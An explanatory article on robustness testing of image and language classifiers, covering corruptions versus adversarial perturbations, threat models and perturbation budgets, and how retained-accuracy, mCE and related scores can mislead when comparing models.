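# Robustness testing of deployed AI models: what retained-accuracy scores measure and what they miss

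## What does a robustness test measure?

A robustness test measures how well an AI model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that should not change the correct answer. The tester counts the model's correct answers on ordinary inputs, then alters the inputs, runs the model again and compares the two counts. For example, adding grain to a photograph of a cat doesn't change the animal it shows, so a model that labels the clean photograph "cat" and the grainy one "frog" has failed on that image.

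ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, describes robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its performance while its inputs or operating circumstances vary. To run a test, a tester would also need to know which performance to measure and which variations to apply. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates these into the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what", and argues that a system can be robust in one setting and fragile in another. For image classifiers, the "what" that should stay stable is usually accuracy. The alterations differ far more from test to test, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which ones the tester used.

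### Classifiers, test sets and clean accuracy

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a picture as a row of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the picture is in colour. Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out the usual notation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The network F turns an input x into one score per class. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest score. An image with scores of 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog" gets the label "cat", as does one with 0.99 for "cat", and both answers count the same towards accuracy.

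Developers train a classifier on correctly labelled examples and hold back a separate labelled test set. The model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly.

The worked examples that follow all use a hypothetical classifier with ten classes, the same number as in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), two datasets widely used in robustness experiments. Its test set holds 1,000 images, 100 for each class. The classifier labels 950 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%, where blind guessing would score about 10%. It gets the other 50 wrong even before they are altered, and a tester has to decide how to treat them.

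### Sampled alterations and searched-for alterations

A corruption is an alteration that nobody chose in order to cause an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, collected 15 kinds, each at five levels of severity, and applied them to images from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes. Much of their list is a catalogue of camera trouble: grain in low light, blur from a moving camera, frost on the lens, fog, the blocky traces of JPEG compression. Where they could, they added chance variation within a single level of severity, so that each foggy image has its own fog. The tester then reports an average. If C is the set of corruptions and f the classifier, the quantity is

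$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x))=y)\,\big]$$

or in words: draw a corruption c, find the share of inputs x that still receive their correct label y, and average over the draws.

An adversarial perturbation is an alteration that someone searched for because it makes the model fail. The altered input is an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2026 paper on why such inputs exist, illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda and a second picture that looks identical to the human eye, to which the network nevertheless gives a different and incorrect label. The matching measure, robust accuracy, has no average over alterations in it:

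$$P\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big)$$

Here δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size the test allows. An image counts as a success only if the model gets it right under every allowed change, including the one most damaging to that particular model.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that a tester can often estimate a model's average performance by taking the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but usually cannot compute the exact worst case. Testers approximate the worst case by attacking the model. When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Random sampling can also miss rare failures that an attacker could find by searching.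 Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure.

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely perceptible changes, found by optimisation, could make deep neural networks misclassify images they had previously got right. They called the altered images adversarial examples. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that one quick calculation per image was often enough to find such changes. The idea of fooling a classifier on purpose is older. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates demonstrations against simple spam filters to 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering the optimisation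 method in 2013.

Szegedy and colleagues also showed that accuracy depends on the type of change made to an image, not only its size. When they added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%.

### How large is the change?

Robustness tests limit how much an attacker can change an image. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, and the label "truck" would then be correct. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and setting it requires a way to measure the distance between two images.

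A grey image of three pixels might have the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.80), on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance between this image and an altered copy is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Altered image | Changes | L∞ distance | L2 distance |
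|---|---|---|---|
| (0.23, 0.46, 0.80) | +0.03, −0.04, 0 | 0.04 | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 |
| (0.24, 0.54, 0.84) | +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 0.04 | √(3 × 0.0016) ≈ 0.069 |
| (0.20, 0.50, 0.86) | 0, 0, +0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Under an L∞ budget of 0.04, the attacker may use either of the top two images but not the bottom one, where a single pixel has moved too far. Under an L2 budget of 0.06, the bottom image is allowed and the middle one is not. Neither budget is stricter overall, because an L∞ limit lets the attacker move every pixel a little, while an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in one pixel. When every pixel moves by the same amount, the gap between the two distances grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and moving each of them by 0.04 produces an L2 distance of about 2.2, although the L∞ distance is still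 0.04. A value of ε is therefore meaningless unless the distance is named.

Both distances stand in for whether a person would still give the image the same label, which is harder to measure. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric perfectly matches human perception, and they leave the search for a better one to later work.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini and colleagues insist that robustness claims need a threat model even when security is not the motive, because without one a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, the photograph of the truck is enough to refute a claim that a model is "robust to attack" if the claim states no budget.

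The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set by training. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and typically can only submit inputs and read the answers. NIST also recognises a range of grey-box cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

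Much of the advantage of white-box access comes from the gradient, a list with one number per pixel that shows whether slightly brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the model's error, and how strongly. An attacker without white-box access can still estimate the gradient from repeated queries, or build a substitute model, attack it, and try the results on the real one.

A robustness test has to assume how much access the attacker has to the model. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they go through the same interface as ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues still recommend assuming white-box access, because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, while the reverse does not hold. Their argument seems right for robustness claims that are meant to last, since secrets about a model's design can leak. When anyone can download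 a model's parameters, attackers normally have white-box access already.

Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack, in the technical sense, seeks one particular wrong output, such as the label "truck" for an image of a cat, and any other label counts as a failure. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output. Against the ten-class classifier, an untargeted attack on a cat image can succeed with any of nine labels and a targeted attack with only one, so the targeted success rate can be lower on the same model with the same budget. The targeted rate also depends on how the tester picks the target. Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. Someone who writes malware wants the malware filter to label it harmless, and gains nothing when the filter flags a harmless program.

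In robustness testing, a targeted attack tries to make the model give a particular wrong answer. In everyday speech, the term suggests an attack aimed at one organisation or system. Here, an attack designed or adjusted against a particular model and its defences is called adaptive. An attack can have either property without the other. For example, someone might test a new model on cat images that were altered long ago, using a different network, to be classified as trucks. This attack is targeted but not adaptive, because every model receives the same images. An attacker who spends a month studying one company's filter and accepts any error is mounting an adaptive, untargeted attack. A report that a model "resisted targeted attacks" may therefore describe a much weaker test than a casual reader would assume.

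### A test run

The ISO/IEC workflow begins with stating the goals. Nemko, a certification company, summarises the remaining steps as planning the tests, running them and interpreting the results. Suppose the goal for the ten-class classifier is to classify images correctly despite the grain of cheap cameras.

The tester first chooses the inputs, here all 1,000 test images. The model should not have been trained on any of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on the corruptions used in the test, and say researchers should state whether they did so. The tester then runs the model on the unaltered images and records the clean result, 950 correct. Next, a script adds random noise of a stated strength to a copy of each image, and each copy keeps its original's label. The model labels the 1,000 noisy copies, and the tester counts the correct answers again.

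Suppose a model with a clean accuracy of 95% gets 855 of 1,000 altered inputs right. Its perturbed accuracy, the share of altered inputs it gets right, is 85.5%. Its retained accuracy, which is perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy, is 90%. The tester then compares the result with the pass mark, the score the model must reach to be declared robust. Even in this simple case, the tester has to state which accuracy the pass mark applies to, because a pass mark of 88% would pass the model on retained accuracy and fail it on perturbed accuracy.

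An adversarial test follows the same order, except that the tester searches for a harmful alteration to each image. The attack tries changes within the budget, guided by the model's gradient or outputs, until the predicted label changes or the attack reaches its effort limit. A tester can reuse one set of noisy copies on many models, but the images found by a search are specific to the model under attack. The final count therefore depends on the effort and skill put into the search as well as on the model.

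According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC classifies checking for a limited drop in performance against an unaltered reference set as a "statistical" method. It distinguishes statistical methods from formal ones, which use mathematical proof, and empirical ones, which rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. A standard dedicated to statistical methods, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), was a draft for comment in December 2025.

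### Who runs the tests, and why

Developers usually run the first robustness tests themselves, before release. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 gives them a further reason to test. Once its provisions for high-risk systems apply, providers must assess their product's conformity before putting it on the market and monitor its performance afterwards. The Act requires robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues complain, sets no metric or threshold for it, so for now providers have much of the choice over which tests their systems must pass.

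The design of a robustness test should depend on the reason for running it. Carlini and colleagues name security as one reason. Another is to learn the worst that could happen in an unpredictable environment, even without an attacker, and a third is to compare machines with people, who cope easily with changes that ruin a classifier's accuracy. Someone protecting a spam filter may reasonably assume that spammers cannot inspect the model, but someone who wants the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system has no reason to make that assumption.

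After a model is released, outsiders test it too. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2017 experiment in which Hosseini and colleagues made Google's public image-recognition service fail by adding impulse noise, or scattered wrong-coloured pixels, to images. NIST describes researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy of its model and using what they learned from the copy against the real system.

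Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. Blur that would be a corruption if a shaky hand caused it becomes an attack when a fraudster chooses it because it gets a page past the detector. The average score on a standard set of blurred images may be a poor guide to how often that fraudster succeeds.

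## How is retained accuracy calculated, and what can the figure hide?

Retained accuracy is a model's accuracy on perturbed inputs divided by its accuracy on clean inputs, and it has been published under several names. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) calls it the "robustness score" and uses it for both corruptions and attacks. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) calls it the "retention rate" and uses it for corruptions, dividing a model's average accuracy on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corrupted ImageNet images by its accuracy on the ordinary images. The paper also reports mean corruption error, a separate measure based on error rates.

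A model has a different retained accuracy for each alteration. Laugros and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to withstand both corruptions and attacks. It retained 95% of its accuracy under JPEG compression, 96% under attack images computed on a different network, and 8% under an attack computed on the ResNet-50 itself. Both attacks used an ε of 0.04.

### Related scores

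The usual reason given for dividing by clean accuracy is to compare models and tasks that start from different levels. *PromptRobust* (2023), a test of nine language models on 13 datasets, gives this reason and introduces the performance drop rate, which is one minus the ratio. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) writes the same quantity as the clean score minus the perturbed score, divided by the clean score.

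Suppose noise breaks 100 of the ten-class classifier's 950 correct answers and repairs 5 of its 50 wrong ones, which leaves 855 correct. The common scores are then:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retained accuracy | 855 ÷ 950 | 90% |
| Drop in points | 95 − 85.5 | 9.5 points |
| Performance drop rate | 1 − 0.90 | 10% |
| Share of correct answers lost | 100 ÷ 950 | 10.5% |
| Effective robustness | 85.5 − expected accuracy | depends on the reference models |

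When an attack causes the losses, the share of correct answers lost is the attack success rate.

Effective robustness is how much more accurate a model is on a new test set than its accuracy on the standard one would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of which had no special training for robustness. Among those 78, accuracy on the standard test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a second test set that other researchers had collected later. A new model that does better on a difficult test set may therefore be a better classifier in general without being any more robust.

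To separate the two, Taori and colleagues fit a line through the ordinary models. The line gives β(a), the accuracy to expect on the difficult test from a model with clean accuracy a. Effective robustness is the model's actual accuracy minus the expected one:

$$\rho=\text{perturbed accuracy}-\beta(\text{clean accuracy})$$

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains that researchers fit the line to the logits of the accuracies, ln(a) − ln(1 − a). The logit is the logarithm of the odds, which are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Suppose the noise divides the odds of every ordinary model by three. A model with 95% clean accuracy has odds of 19 to 1, so its expected odds under noise are 6.33 to 1, an accuracy of 86.4%. The ten-class classifier reaches 85.5%, so its effective robustness is −0.9 points.

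Retained accuracy still depends on clean accuracy, even though the ratio divides by it. In this example, an ordinary model with 70% clean accuracy would fall to about 43.8% under the same noise, retaining 62.5% of its accuracy, while an ordinary model at 95% would retain 90.9%. Their retained accuracies differ by 28 points, although both models sit exactly on the line and have an effective robustness of zero.

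A method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on the shifted test. Taori and colleagues found this with models trained to resist attacks. On a test that used the worst of several neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without the protective training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and count a method as useful only if both figures are positive.

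### Broken and repaired answers

Retained accuracy is a net figure. If a model gets C clean inputs right, and the alteration breaks B of those answers and repairs G others, then

$$\text{retained accuracy}=\frac{C-B+G}{C}=1-\frac{B}{C}+\frac{G}{C}$$

For the ten-class classifier, retained accuracy is 100% − 10.5% + 0.5% = 90%. Repairs barely matter here because the model has only 50 wrong answers to repair, but they can matter far more for a weaker model. If a model's correct answers fall from 700 to 665, it retains 95%. The noise may have broken 35 correct answers and repaired none, or it may have broken 335 and repaired all 300 wrong ones. The model loses 5% of its correct answers in the first case and 48% in the second.

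Under an attack, retained accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack breaks 100 of those correct answers. The model still gets 850 right, so its retained accuracy is 850/950, or 89.5%, and the attack success rate is 10.5%. A tester who runs the attack on all 1,000 images has to keep counting the original 50 errors as errors, even if the attack happens to push a few of them onto the right label, because any attack budget allows the attacker to leave an image unchanged.

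Noise is added to every image, including those the model first got wrong, and a few of those wrong answers become right by luck. The same happens with text. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a program that labels medical articles by type, such as "randomized controlled trial". They swapped the diseases, drugs and places in each text for others and scrambled some words, while trying to keep the correct labels the same. The program lost 25.4% of the correct labels it had first assigned. Its recall, the share of all correct labels that it finds, fell from 0.658 to 0.513, a relative fall of 22.0%. Recall fell by less because the program found some correct labels on the altered text that it had missed on the original.

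Retained accuracy can exceed 100% when repairs outnumber losses. *J&H* (2025) tested language models on legal questions and, in one condition, added the correct legal provisions to the input. LLaMA3's accuracy rose from 0.679 to 0.834, a retained accuracy of 123% and a performance drop rate of −22.8%. This is an unusual robustness result because the change to the input gave the model useful information.

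*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with calculating the drop rate for each question and then averaging the results. A question whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop rate of 87.5%, but one that rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a drop rate of −700%, so a few improvements can dominate the average. If the model got the original question wrong and some altered versions right, calculating the rate requires dividing by zero. Testers then leave the question out, which removes cases in which the alteration helped.

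Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, an existing statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p}-2\arcsin\sqrt{c}$$

Here c is the clean score and p the perturbed one. Dividing h by π puts it on a scale from −1 to 1, where a rise and an equal fall have the same size but opposite signs. The tester can also average the sizes and ignore the signs, so that gains and losses don't cancel. In one experiment, Granite-Instruct, an IBM language model, classified short statements as abusive or not. Its accuracy was 0.60 on the original statements and 0.59 on versions with typing errors, changed capitals or new wording. The signed average was −0.01 and the unsigned one 0.10. Retained accuracy would be about 98%, so the model would look almost unaffected, although a fair number of its answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

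### The same names for different quantities

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers use the same terms for different calculations. "Robust accuracy" can mean worst-case accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues use it for average accuracy under corruption. Ming and colleagues use it for the F1 score on altered text, which is a different measure from accuracy and combines recall with precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct.

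HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a guide to testing models under attack, uses "robust" for performance on all samples and "adversarial" for performance on only those the model got right before the attack. Holistic AI's *Metrics* also limits "adversarial accuracy" to inputs the model first answered correctly. If an attack breaks 100 of the ten-class classifier's 950 correct answers, its robust accuracy in HEART's sense is 850 ÷ 1,000, or 85%, and its adversarial accuracy is 850 ÷ 950, or 89.5%.

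HEART suggests subtracting either figure from clean accuracy to see how well the model withstood the attack. For the same damage, the first subtraction gives a fall of 10 points and the second gives 5.5. The second seems to be a mistake, because the two accuracies have different denominators. The adversarial figure covers only the 950 images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy on those images is 100%, so the fall is 10.5 points.

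Some names are more misleading still:

- **Fooling rate.** Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, define it as correct predictions on clean images divided by correct predictions on altered ones. For the noisy images this gives 950 ÷ 855, or 1.11. It is the retention rate upside down, and despite its name it isn't the share of images on which the model was fooled.
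- **Robust ratio.** Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, compare a standard classifier with one trained to resist attacks. They measure how far each falls below the standard classifier's clean accuracy when attacked, and divide the resistant model's shortfall by the standard model's. Suppose clean accuracy is 95%, and under attack the standard model scores 15% and the resistant one 75%. The ratio is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Gulshad and colleagues describe the ratio as the fraction of accuracy recovered, but their formula gives the fraction of the loss that remains. A later paper uses "robust ratio" for a third quantity, unrelated to either accuracy.
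- **Performance drop rate.** *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) calculates it from ROUGE-L, a measure of how far a generated text overlaps with a reference text. In *Robustness Over Time* the clean score can also be the rate at which a model refuses forbidden requests. A 10% drop in text overlap and a 10% drop in refusals have little in common besides the formula.

The simplest protection is to publish the ratio with the figures behind it, so that readers can calculate whichever score they prefer. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), a study of language models, reports clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate, performance drop rate and the average number of queries an attack needed.

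### Weak models and random guessers

Retained accuracy can rank a worse model above a better one. Compare the ten-class classifier with a weaker model on the same noisy images:

| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class classifier | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| Weaker model | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Random guesser | about 100 | about 100 | about 100% |

The weaker model loses a smaller share of its accuracy under noise, so it is more robust in that narrow sense, but it classifies 190 fewer noisy images correctly. The ten-class classifier is therefore the better choice for a cheap camera that takes noisy images.

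Taori and colleagues give a similar example, in which one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, even though it is slightly less accurate on the harder test. That usage is reasonable for someone studying what makes models lose accuracy, but it is a poor guide for a buyer, who is affected by all the errors, whatever their cause.

A model that guesses at random is the extreme case. It ignores the image, so altering the image doesn't affect its guesses. Laugros and colleagues warn that their own score would make an untrained model with random outputs appear completely robust to any corruption. They therefore check that two models have similar accuracy on clean images before comparing their robustness scores.

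Laugros and colleagues advise against comparing retained accuracy between models whose clean accuracies differ. This precaution works, but it also removes most of the reason for using the ratio to rank models. If two models have the same clean accuracy, retained accuracy ranks them in the same order as perturbed accuracy. The ratio changes the ranking only when clean accuracies differ.

One possible repair is to count only the accuracy above chance. For ten equally common classes, the tester subtracts 10 points from both accuracies before dividing:

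$$\frac{\text{perturbed accuracy}-10\%}{\text{clean accuracy}-10\%}$$

After subtracting chance, the ten-class classifier gets 75.5 ÷ 85, or 88.8%, and the weaker model gets 56.5 ÷ 60, or 94.2%. The random guesser no longer has a perfect score, because its result is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The weaker model is still ahead because subtracting chance only removes the credit for lucky guesses. Its advantage came from having fewer correct answers to start with and losing a smaller share of them.

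The correction also requires a known chance level, which is easy to find for ten equal-sized classes but much harder for a model that writes free text. An attacker can push accuracy below chance by steering the model away from the right label, which makes the corrected score negative.

### Losses concentrated in one class

Suppose the ten-class classifier gets 95 of the 100 clean images right in every class. If noise makes it misclassify another nine or ten images per class, the number of correct answers falls from 950 to about 855. If noise instead makes it misclassify every cat but doesn't affect the other nine classes, the total falls by 95, also to 855. Retained accuracy is 90% in both cases, so the figure doesn't show whether the errors are spread across classes or concentrated in one.

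Real gaps between classes can be nearly as stark. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) studied CIFAR-10 classifiers after adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. The attack moved each pixel by up to 8/255, in repeated small steps guided by the gradient. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results for one model were:

| Class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Retained accuracy |
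|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 93.9% | 65.7% | 70% |
| All ten classes | 84.5% | 43.6% | 52% |
| Cat | 67.2% | 17.6% | 26% |

Under attack, the adversarially trained model still classified many of the car images correctly but few of the cat images, so the average of 52% doesn't represent either class well. The model with ordinary training showed no such gap under attack, but only because the attack succeeded on every image of every class.

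Later work suggests that this model was no exception. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across datasets, network designs and training schedules, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. It attributes part of the gap to the model confusing classes that have similar features. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes measuring these gaps without running attacks, credits Benz and colleagues with first documenting differences in robust accuracy of more than 30 points between classes.

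Developers can try to narrow the gap between classes by giving the weakest ones more weight in training. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes several such methods, including some that focus on the single worst class. However, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports that adjusting the weights reduced overall accuracy or robustness. A model that treats its classes more evenly could therefore get a lower retained accuracy than one that performs poorly on a class such as cats.

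Uneven losses also occur without an attacker. In the test by Ming and colleagues, the original program's F1 score fell by 0.095 overall but by 0.192 for randomized controlled trials in humans. For someone who uses the program to find those trials, the overall figure understates the loss by about half.

A tester can expose a class failure that the average alone would hide by also reporting the lowest class score. With 100 images per class, that score has a larger sampling error than the average over the full set, but a drop from 95 correct answers to none will still be obvious.

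### Two attempts to improve the score

Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, designed a score meant to take clean accuracy into account. CHAOS tests how well models answer questions about charts after blurring, fading, typing errors and other alterations, each at three levels of severity. For one level, with clean accuracy A and perturbed accuracy P, the score is

$$R=1-\frac{1-P}{(P/A)^2+1/A}$$

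and the final score is the average over the levels. The numerator is the error rate under the alteration. The denominator contains the squared retained accuracy, so a model that retains more gets a smaller penalty.

For competent models, the formula works roughly as Moured and colleagues intended. On average across the three levels of visual alteration, OpenAI's GPT-4o retained 82% of its clean accuracy and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL retained 80%. But Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate on the altered charts, at 70% against 59%, and has a higher CHAOS score, at 81.8 against 79.5 out of 100.

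The formula behaves badly elsewhere. Applied to the ten-class examples, and to a few extreme ones, it gives:

| Model | Clean → perturbed accuracy | Retained accuracy | CHAOS formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class classifier | 95% → 85.5% | 90% | 0.922 |
| Weaker model | 70% → 66.5% | 95% | 0.856 |
| Weaker model, unharmed by noise | 70% → 70% | 100% | 0.876 |
| Random guesser | 10% → 10% | 100% | 0.918 |
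| Strong model, total failure | 95% → 0% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Very weak model, total failure | 10% → 0% | 0% | 0.900 |

The ten-class classifier now ranks above the weaker model, which improves on the plain ratio. But the random guesser scores almost as high as the classifier, and higher than a model that gets 70% right with or without noise. The formula doesn't generally give 1 to a model that loses nothing or 0 to one that fails completely, although Moured and colleagues write that it does. A complete failure scores 1 − A, where A is clean accuracy, so a model that starts with an accuracy of 0.1 and loses all of it scores 0.9. The cause is the term 1/A, which grows as clean accuracy falls and shrinks the penalty toward zero.

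Lyu, Jin and Das (2024), in *Is it the model or the metric*, object that accuracy does not measure how confident a model is. If a deepfake detector's confidence falls from near certainty to about 50% but its label stays the same, its accuracy does not change. Their robust ratio is the share of inputs for which the probability of the predicted label moves by no more than a chosen bound, b, under every change within the budget.

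A test of the robust ratio on three deepfake detectors used 7,680 images and a small set of videos. Under the same attack, the detectors had similar accuracies, but their robust ratios differed and depended heavily on the chosen bound. The ratio therefore captures something that accuracy misses, which may well matter to a hospital that acts on a model's output probabilities.

The robust ratio doesn't solve the problem of the random guesser. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a detector that calls every image real with a probability of 0.99 has a perfect robust ratio. Lyu and colleagues offer the measure as a complement to accuracy under attack, and it is not enough on its own. A small change in probability can also matter more than a large one. With b set at 0.05, a detector whose probability for "fake" falls from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as stable on an image, although its answer has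 changed to "real".

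## How is accuracy measured under noise and everyday corruption?

Testers usually measure accuracy under everyday corruption by applying a fixed set of alterations to a test set and averaging the results. For images, the best-known set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. Tests of language models, and of models that read text and images together, work in much the same way. The tests differ in how they combine the results, which alone can change a score from 90% to 50%.

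### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes ImageNet-C as a set of altered copies of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Each image has one copy for each of 15 corruptions at each of five severities, which makes 75 copies per image and 3.75 million in total.

The tester starts with a model that has not trained on these corruptions and records its error rate on the clean images, E_clean. The next step is to record its error rate for each corruption c at each severity s. For each corruption, the tester adds up the five error rates and divides the sum by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The result is the corruption error, and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE:

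$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c$$

AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. AlexNet's average error is 81.9% under fog but only 56.5% under changes in brightness. A model with an error of 50% on both would have a corruption error of 61% for fog and 88% for brightness, because it improves on AlexNet far more in fog. The division also gives easy corruptions more weight. An extra point of error adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise, where AlexNet's error is 92.3%. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any reference model would work, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average of error rates.

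A model can get a good mCE simply by being more accurate in general. The relative mCE therefore subtracts each model's clean error first, and averages this quantity over the 15 corruptions:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Under Gaussian noise, the error of a ResNet-50 rises from 23.9% to about 70.9%, an increase of 47.0 points. AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45.1 points. The ResNet-50's corruption error of 80% suggests progress, but its relative corruption error is 104% because its error increased slightly more than AlexNet's.

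| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that mean corruption error (mCE) fell mostly because accuracy on clean images improved. Some newer and larger designs, such as ResNeXt-101, improved on both measures.

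The conclusion about ResNet depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. Converting the published scores back into accuracies gives AlexNet an average of about 21% on the corrupted images and ResNet-50 about 39%. AlexNet loses 35 points and ResNet-50 loses 37, so robustness did not improve by that measure. But AlexNet retains 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 retains 51%, which is a clear gain in retained accuracy.

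Relative mCE can also depend heavily on one mild corruption. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, and dividing by such a small number magnifies other models' losses. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative corruption error of 229% on JPEG images. Its relative mCE is 117.9%, but would be about 110% if JPEG compression were excluded.

An mCE also means little without the name of the reference model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies the same formula to models that answer questions about images, but on one of its two question sets it divides by the errors of Google's Gemma-3-12B. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B scores 62.9% on that set, which is close to ResNeXt-101's 62.2%, but the two scores are not comparable.

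### Averages and worst cases

An average over corruptions doesn't show whether the same images fail each time. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images under five corruptions and gets 90% right under each one, so each corruption produces 100 errors. If the same 100 images fail every time, the model is right under all five corruptions on 900 images, or 90%. If a different 100 fail each time, 500 images fail at least once, and the model is right under all five on only 50%. In general, if a_i is the accuracy under corruption i, then

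$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-a_i)\Big)\;\le\;\text{share right under all}\;\le\;\min_i a_i$$

If the five failures were independent, the share of images classified correctly under all five corruptions would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Real failures probably overlap more than that, because some images are difficult under any corruption. If the ten-class classifier scored 90% under each corruption and always got its 50 clean errors wrong, each corruption could cause only 50 new errors, and the lower limit on that share would rise from 50% to 70%.

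"Worst case" can therefore refer to two different numbers. One is the accuracy under the single most damaging corruption, which is 90% in this example. The other is the share of images that the model gets right under all five corruptions, which is somewhere between 50% and 90%. The second number suits a user whose camera may encounter any of the five conditions and who needs the model to get each image right in all of them.

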